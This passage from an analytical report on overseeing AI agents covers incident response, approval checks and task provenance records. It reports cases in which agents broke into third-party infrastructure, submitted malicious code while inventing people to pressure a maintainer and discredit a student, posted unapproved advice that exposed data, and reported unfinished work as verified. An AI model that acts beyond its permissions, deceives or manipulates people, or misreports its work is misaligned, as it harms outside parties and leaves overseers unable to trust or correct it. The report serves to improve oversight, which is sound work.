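OpenAI's new rules for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than the monitoring. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, as far as the published account shows, the run continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default after a severe alert, and Singapore's framework recommends a similar default for approvals. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

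Singh would go further and require a safety team to assess what both the researchers and the security staff had found before any restart. The team could refuse permission even after the faulty service was working again, and the company would have to write down its evidence and reasons. Writing such a note on 7 July would have taken an hour or two. It would not have guaranteed a better decision, but it might have exposed the missing information, because someone would have had to ask the on-call staff what they had seen.

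### How far the case applies to ordinary agents

A company that uses a released product should expect such behaviour much less often. The main model was a research prototype trained to be unusually persistent, and the tests ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI reports that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Because the main model was a prototype, a released product's system card could not have warned anyone about it.

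The organisational failures did not depend on those test conditions. Ordinary companies also let programs share accounts and have different people run software and investigate suspicious logins. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. An ordinary firm might likewise treat an agent's strange behaviour as a software fault and close the matter once the software works.

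The case partly supports and partly weakens the argument about governing the task. OpenAI had a fairly full trace of each run, which is more than most critics ask for, but this did not prevent the break-in. A reviewer could also have read one transcript carefully and missed how a discovery in it helped agents on other tasks. Bohr discussed coordination between agents as a theoretical problem, and in this case it was a large part of what happened.

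Examining the tasks might have helped. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had no acceptable way to finish. If reporting that a task had no solution had counted as finishing, some agents might have stopped early. OpenAI now plans to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

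### The UK test in which a reviewer refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a similar incident a week after OpenAI announced its own. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took actions against real people or organisations.

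In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to a public open-source project. The agent also invented several people, who urged the project's maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, helped the maintainer by warning that the proposed change contained malware. AISI says a member of the public, apparently Demir, suspected the code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment. The agent responded by staging a conversation among several supposed people to try to discredit Demir, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026).

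These two people had advantages that someone answering routine permission prompts usually lacks. They could read the proposed change itself, while a prompt may contain only a short command or a label such as "Pay invoice 1182". Demir could also test the code, which gave them evidence that did not come from the agent.

The request came from a stranger, so the maintainer had no long record of harmless actions to rely on. Refusing it would also cause little disruption, because the project could carry on without the change. By contrast, a programmer who refuses an agent's command holds up their own work, and a manager who refuses a payment may have to explain the delay to the supplier. The discussion was also public, so somebody with the right knowledge could join in. Few companies let outsiders see their agents' approval requests, but they could show them to a colleague.

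A single case can't show which of these advantages mattered most, or whether the maintainer would have refused without Demir's warning. Many small projects have one busy maintainer and no volunteer who tests suspicious code. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI's response was also quicker than OpenAI's. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system in an unusual way. The team that ran the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found the malicious change. AISI had ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The people who received the alert could get an explanation from those who understood the test, and somebody had the authority to stop it.

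This comparison makes AISI look a little better than it should. AISI had 122 runs to examine, whereas OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The activity AISI found was plainly malicious and aimed at a real project, so it was harder to interpret as harmless. OpenAI's announcement had also been public for a week, and anyone who had read it would have taken such an alert more seriously. Even so, AISI's monitoring detected the agents' unsanctioned actions three days after they began. AISI attributes the delay to its use of general security monitoring, and is now building tools that monitor evaluations as they run.

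### Two hours of exposed data at Meta

In March 2026 the technology publication The Information described an incident at Meta, based on an internal incident report. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer on the forum without first asking the engineer. The advice was wrong, and because the employee followed it, engineers could see company and user data without permission for about two hours. Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

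The agent never opened the data or changed a permission. A trace of its run would have ended with the forum post, which may have looked like a helpful answer. An access log would presumably have shown an employee making a change with valid permission. Records of the agent alone would not have been enough to understand the exposure, because a reviewer would have needed to connect the question, the agent's post and the employee's action.

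Requiring approval before the post might have prevented the exposure, but only if the engineer had recognised that the advice was wrong. The employee who followed the advice was in effect another human check on the agent. Press accounts do not explain how Meta discovered the problem or which records it used, so the case reveals little about how well Meta's logs worked. It does show that an agent can cause harm through a person who is authorised to act.

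### What case reports cannot show

These cases do not show how often agents misbehave. The clearest figures come from AISI, which found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. But all ten runs came from one difficult challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it could not succeed within the rules. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

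The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly companies search their old records, and a company that never searches will have fewer to report, whatever its agents have done. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties after searching its records of past training and testing. Most of these cases were less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and the search was still going on.

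It is equally hard to tell how often reviewers make mistakes. The advice of 27 June was wrong in hindsight, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff had rightly let pass. Suppose they had handled 300 that year and only this one mattered. A rule to stop the test after every alert would have prevented the break-in but interrupted 299 harmless tests. That rule might still be justified, given the damage, but a report on the one failure does not include the numbers needed to decide.

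Successful checks rarely produce a report. If a manager refuses a suspicious payment, the company keeps its money and has little reason to publish an account. The refusal in the AISI case became known because the agent acted on a public website and AISI chose to disclose it. A collection of incident reports will therefore make human approval look worse than it is. Companies also have reasons to keep their failures private, so the reports may also leave out many cases where approval failed.

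An organisation can estimate these numbers itself. It would count the alerts and approval requests that its staff let pass and those they stopped, then have someone with access to the full records examine a random sample of both.

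## Trials of records kept for each task

Critics of model cards, access logs and approval checkpoints want organisations to keep a record of each task as well. Several researchers tested such records in 2026. Most of the trials were small, and the researchers had usually designed the records themselves.

### Three kinds of provenance

Salas built MATRIX, a prototype that records an agent's work and controls when a task may start and finish. It keeps three kinds of provenance.

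Decision provenance identifies the rules and facts behind a decision. A company's files contain drafts, expired exceptions and policies meant for other departments, and an agent that searches them will find some of these along with the policy that applies. Salas calls the agent's citations sound if every document it cites governs the case, and complete if it cites every document needed to justify the decision.

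Execution provenance connects each obligation to evidence that the agent met it. Salas calls this evidence a receipt, and a countersigned contract is one example. Something other than the agent checks the receipt against the task's definition of done.

Change provenance links each piece of work to the versions of the rules and facts it relied on, so when a policy changes, MATRIX can reopen only the affected work.

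### Agents that report unfinished work as done

Receipts are needed because agents do not always report their own work accurately. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks that one agent had failed on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line jobs. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in all 35 it said it had verified every requirement.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted false claims in agents' reports by type. The largest group, 235 claims (69.3%), overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the code to the wrong branch, so the pull request it was supposed to update did not change.

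Telling agents to check their results may not prevent false reports. In one part of *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), agents falsely reported completion 21 times. In six of those cases, the agent had checked the target, found nothing there and reported success anyway. These cases come from collections of only failed tasks or false claims, so they don't show how often agents' reports are wrong overall.

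The check can be very simple. In an example from *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), an agent claims to have emailed a report, and the software rejects the claim because it cannot retrieve the source the agent cited. *StructAgent* (2026) describes an agent that had to enter the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet but declared the task done after filling 8 cells. A separate check of the cells kept the task open until all 21 had a city.

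### Same outcome, different provenance

Salas compared MATRIX with simpler workflows that used the same language model, Phi-4.

| Measure | Simpler workflow | MATRIX |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with the expected action | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Runs that cited a document with no authority over the case | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Runs that closed a task without valid evidence | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Tasks repeated after a policy change, over three runs | 18 | 3 |

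The first two rows come from five invented company decisions, each run three times. The two workflows tied on the actions they chose, but the simpler one cited an unofficial research note when handling a proposal to use biometric data, and cited irrelevant rules for a harmless change of theme. It repeated each error in all three runs, so the six faulty runs represent only two different errors.

MATRIX also used an extra step in which the model judged which documents applied, so it made 36 model calls in total, compared with 30. That step, rather than the record, may explain the better citations. Another version of MATRIX, which ran the extra step even on harmless cases, accepted an irrelevant exception in 2 of 15 runs.

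The third row covers approving a new supplier, a task with six obligations. The agent claimed to have completed a data-processing agreement but lacked the required evidence. The simpler workflow accepted the claim, even though the model had already reviewed its own plan. MATRIX kept the task open. In a follow-up, MATRIX requested the missing evidence and closed the task after receiving a countersigned agreement. Salas designed the simpler workflow to accept the agent's own claims, so this test shows how MATRIX works more than it measures a benefit.

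For the last row, Salas changed a privacy rule after the agent had finished all six tasks, and the change affected only one of them. MATRIX repeated only that task. The simpler workflow had no record of which tasks depended on the rule, so it repeated all six. Both ended up compliant with the new rule. Repeating only the affected tasks requires complete links between rules and tasks, because a missing link would leave outdated work in place. *AgentTrails* (2026) tries to reconstruct such links from logs, but researchers have no standard test of whether the reconstructed links are right.

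### The completeness rule that blocked every valid case

Another of Salas's rules let the model decide a case only if certain kinds of official source were present. Otherwise, the case went to a person. In 12 runs with a missing source, the model never suggested asking for help, but the rule sent the case to a person every time. The rule raised no false alarms in 120 runs with complete sources, but those runs repeated only 12 cases, and Salas wrote both the cases and the rule.

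Salas then tried the rule on 30 case files that separate AI agents had prepared. Other AI agents, which could not see the rule, judged 23 of the files incomplete and 7 complete. The rule blocked all 30, so it scored 77% accuracy without distinguishing complete files from incomplete ones. After a repair, Salas tried again with 40 files, and the rule let through only 3 of the 20 complete ones.

The software had enforced the rule correctly both times, but the rule's definition of a complete file did not match the reviewers'. A company that bought such a system with ready-made rules might have the same problem.

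All of Salas's tests used small synthetic cases, and Salas wrote most of them. Repeating a case three times shows whether the output is stable, but it adds no new kind of case. Nobody measured how much time people would spend on reviews. In a later test, an experimental version of the checker wrongly closed two of three deceptive tasks because a revised answer from the model bypassed the final check. Salas has since fixed this fault, which did not affect the tests in the table.

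### A generic procedure and a definition of done

In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested whether a definition of done improves the agent's work. They used CHI-Bench, a set of 75 simulated healthcare tasks in three areas. In prior authorization, a doctor's office asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance. In utilization management, the insurer reviews such requests. Care management coordinates a patient's continuing care.

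Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it received only the task. In the second, it also received the same general operating procedure for every task, about 5,200 characters long. In the third, it also received general advice on making decisions and a definition of done for each case. The definition drew on the case's documents and on published standards, not on the benchmark's hidden answers. An attempt passed only if it met every required check.

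| Area (25 tasks each) | Task only | Generic procedure | Task-specific definition of done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 24% | 40% | 68% |
| Utilization management | 8% | 16% | 39.2% |
| Care management | 40% | 56% | 40% |

These results are for a single attempt. When the system could choose among five attempts, the definition of done reached 84% in prior authorization and 44% in utilization management. In prior authorization, the most useful correction was having the agent use the doctor's codes from the patient's chart, even where a textbook would recommend others.

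The care-management results are hard to compare. An AI judge graded the agent's writing subjectively, and the simulated patients sometimes consented and sometimes refused. The second and third conditions used different versions of the simulated patient, and the figure for the first came from the public leaderboard.

The prior authorization results are more doubtful, because Johnson and Naimi had refined the case facts after studying failures on the same 25 tasks. They therefore kept the instructions fixed and ran the tasks again with and without those facts. The agent passed 68% with them and 48% without. So the general instructions accounted for 24 of the 44 percentage points gained over the unaided agent, and the case facts for the other 20. The agent passed seven tasks only with the case facts and two only without them, a difference too small to rule out chance. A test on new tasks would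 be more convincing.

More instructions did not always help. On a weaker model, the generic procedure reduced passes from 2 in 20 to 1 in 20, while one sentence telling the agent to re-read what it had saved raised them to 4 in 20. These differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

In this trial, the definition of done was an instruction to the agent, and no separate checker kept tasks open until a receipt arrived. Johnson and Naimi measured whether the work was correct, not whether an outsider could review it. Still, a company might find it easier to justify writing definitions of done if they also improve the agent's work.

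### Evidence packages for open-source software

Volunteers who maintain open-source software receive a growing number of changes written with AI agents, and must decide which to review closely. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a manifest, a file in which a project states how risky a change to each part of the software is and what evidence the contributor must supply. The contributor's agent then prepares a package that lists the risk level, test results, known limitations and any missing evidence, and includes a person's confirmation.

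In the first part of the trial, 15 people prepared packages for 45 tasks with the help of agents. All 45 packages had the correct risk level and review status, and 41 passed a strict check of their format. The other four lacked details such as the command used for a test.

The agents paused for a person to review each draft. None of the 45 reviews changed the risk level or the evidence. The drafts were already right on the main points, so the trial cannot show whether people checked them carefully or approved them without careful checking. Planting a few errors in the drafts would have shown which they did.

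A different group of 15 people, also working with AI agents, reviewed prepared changes and produced 75 reviews. With the packages, 37 of 38 reviews gave the project's exact risk level. With only the usual materials, such as a description, the changed code and test output, 15 of 37 did. Reviewers with the packages could also see whether evidence was missing and whether a person had taken responsibility for the change. On a scale from 1 to 7, reviewers rated the support from the packages at 6.14 and the support from the usual materials at 3.27.

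The gap in risk levels is less surprising given that the packages included a risk summary, while the usual materials did not include the project's risk rules. The usual materials were enough for the low-risk documentation change. The trial shows that reviewers can find and use information written down for them. It did not test whether they found more bugs in the code.

### AZOWL, a working example

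Hong tested the task-tracking product AZOWL AgentOps on a case where the delivery address for a report changed after somebody approved the delivery but before the agent sent the report. AZOWL sent nothing and asked for approval of the new address under the same task.

This is the closest any trial came to the changed bank details on invoice 1182, but it is weak evidence. The comparison consisted of 28 synthetic runs with mock services, and an ordinary application with custom code also refused to send the report. Hong did not test whether AZOWL could finish the job after a second approval. The order of events also differs, because on invoice 1182 the account changed before the manager approved the payment. The company would therefore have needed to show the manager that the account was new.

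### A task record for invoice 1182

Suppose the company requires staff to phone a supplier, on a number already on file, before using new bank details. The table shows an invented record of the task when the agent asks the manager to approve the payment. The last column lists what the company could already get from the model card, the access log and the approval.

| Field | Entry | Available from existing instruments? |
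|---|---|---|
| Task | Pay invoice 1182, $48,000, due this week | Partly: invoice number in the approval request |
| Authority | Company's instruction to pay approved invoices | No |
| Agent | Account, model, version of instructions | Partly: account in the log, model described in the card |
| Applicable rule | Phone the supplier before using new bank details | No |
| Facts and sources | Invoice approved; new account number from an email received by the accounts mailbox | Partly: the log shows that the agent read the mailbox |
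| Unknown | Whether the supplier sent the email | No |
| Steps taken | Read mailbox, changed supplier record, queued payment, with times | Yes: log |
| Values changed | Old and new account numbers | Partly: the log shows that the record changed |
| Action to approve | Pay $48,000 to the new account | Partly: "Pay invoice 1182" in the approval request |
| Approver | Manager's name, answer and time (no answer yet) | Yes: approval |
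| Definition of done | Note of the phone call; bank's confirmation of the payment | No |
| Receipts | Phone call: missing. Bank: not yet due | No |
| Status | Blocked: nobody has confirmed the new account | No |
| Depends on | Current account number in the supplier record | No |

The existing instruments supply two of the fourteen fields in full and five in part. The manager could see the problem from the status alone. An auditor could later find the missing phone call without searching three systems.

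The company also has to decide when the software checks for the note of the phone call. If it checks only when the agent tries to close the task, the payment may already have been sent. The software should therefore require the note both before the agent sends the payment and before it closes the task.

Software should fill in as many fields as possible. An agent that believed the email would have no reason to list its sender as unknown, but software can mark every new account as unconfirmed until a call is logged. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) likewise builds its list of events from the recorded tool calls instead of the agent's summary.

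A reviewer can't check a record that nobody created. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) argues that a reviewer needs both enough evidence for each claim and a list, fixed in advance, that shows what is missing. The company could compare its list of tasks with the supplier database's access log. Any change of bank details that doesn't belong to a listed task would need an explanation, so the company should keep the access log even if its task records are excellent.

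### Who writes the definition of done

An agent should not set the criteria for finishing its own task, since it could choose easy ones. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* has software derive those criteria from the request before the software receives any of the work. An agent asked to repair a program then cannot treat passing the tests it was given as the whole goal.

Deriving the criteria early prevents this kind of cheating, but the criteria can still be wrong. The hiring agent in the earlier example rejected an applicant because an old job description required a forklift licence. If the company had derived the criteria from the same document, the checker would have approved the rejection.

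Someone who knows the work has to write the definition and keep it up to date. That is fairly easy for supplier payments, because accountants already have procedures for them. It is much harder when the quality of the work is a matter of opinion, as in the care-management tasks, where Johnson and Naimi saw no gain from a case-specific definition.

### The cost of blocking valid work

A wrongly blocked payment can incur a late fee and annoy the supplier. False blocks also occur when a second agent does the checking. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts figures from clinical trial reports. One variant kept a figure only if a second agent could reproduce it, and 53% of the figures it removed were correct. When the second agent didn't find a figure, it couldn't tell whether the figure was absent from the report or had been overlooked.

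Canale (2026) points out in *The Last Human Gate* that automating most cases can still increase total human work. Suppose a clerk spends 5 minutes on each of 400 invoices a week, or 2,000 minutes. An agent handles 90% of them, and its checks block the other 40. If keeping the rules up to date takes 300 minutes a week, the company saves time only if staff resolve the blocked invoices in less than 42.5 minutes each, on average. Trying to reach a supplier who doesn't answer the phone could easily take longer.

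Canale's own tests suggest first automating the checks that ordinary software can do. Three language models reviewed synthetic company projects, and the best one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 95% of the individual reviews but completed only 77% of projects without a failed review. Ordinary software passed all 1,700 reviews when given the rules and facts in a structured form. It can check whether an account has a note of a phone call, but a model or a person would have to judge whether an email looks genuine, and some of those judgements would be wrong.

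### Privacy

Task records can hold a lot of private material, but they need not include everything the agent read or wrote. Gao and colleagues leave the contributor's prompts, failed attempts and the agent's reasoning out of the package because, they argue, maintainers need evidence about the change, not about how the contributor works.

The auditor does need the email for invoice 1182. The record could contain a link to it and a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone later altered the email, the hash would no longer match. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) uses hashes in its receipts in much the same way. A hash cannot restore a deleted email, so the company has to keep the original for as long as someone may want to review the payment.

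### More paperwork for the same tired reviewers

People who approve commands without reading them may do the same with task records. A record's layout seems to affect how often people notice errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in one of their small studies, presented finished tasks to people in different formats. People recognised wrong answers 65% of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements, and 39% when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps. However, the team did not test the formats on the same mix of tasks, and the display it built next, described earlier, did little to improve accuracy.

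Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *DiscoveryAgent*. They built an agent for scientific research that saves a structured record of every step, then planted errors in a paper about the agent's work and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four had the paper and the code, and found one planted error between them. The other four also had the records and an AI agent that could search them, and found an average of 3.5 each.

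With four people per group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The second group had both better records and an AI assistant, so the experiment can't show which one helped. Queen and colleagues partly separated the two effects in another test, where they altered claims in the reports of three research systems and had the same AI models look for the alterations. The models did best with DiscoveryAgent's structured records. With the unstructured logs of a coding agent, all three models missed that the report had dropped a warning about reusing test data, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

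These results suggest that a company should not give reviewers a longer form and expect them to read all of it. Software can check the routine fields, an AI agent can search the rest, and people can spend their time on the cases that remain doubtful. The trial had reviewers look for errors in one paper for one hour, so it does not show how they would do after months of checking routine invoices.

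### Accurate records of wrong judgements

A complete and accurate record can still contain a bad decision. When the model in Salas's test applied an irrelevant exception, MATRIX recorded that choice accurately. *When May an Agent Stop?* states explicitly that its certificates show that the trace supports an answer, not that the answer is true.

*ProReviewer* (2026) offers some evidence on where such errors arise. It describes an AI system that reviews scientific papers and logs the evidence for each criticism. Two people checked 120 criticisms against the log, and the log against the papers. More of the failures came from misreading the paper (for example, taking a number from the wrong row of a table) than from drawing conclusions the log didn't support. Anyone who checked the criticisms only against the log would have missed the misreadings.

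Neat records can make an agent's errors more convincing. In the final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one display put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent believed it had met, even if the agent was wrong. This display made people more confident in wrong answers.

The same thing could happen with invoice 1182. An employee might phone the number given in the suspicious email, reach the criminal and record that the supplier had confirmed the account. The task would then meet its definition of done. If the note had to include the number dialled, software could compare it with the number in the company's files and block the payment if the two didn't match.
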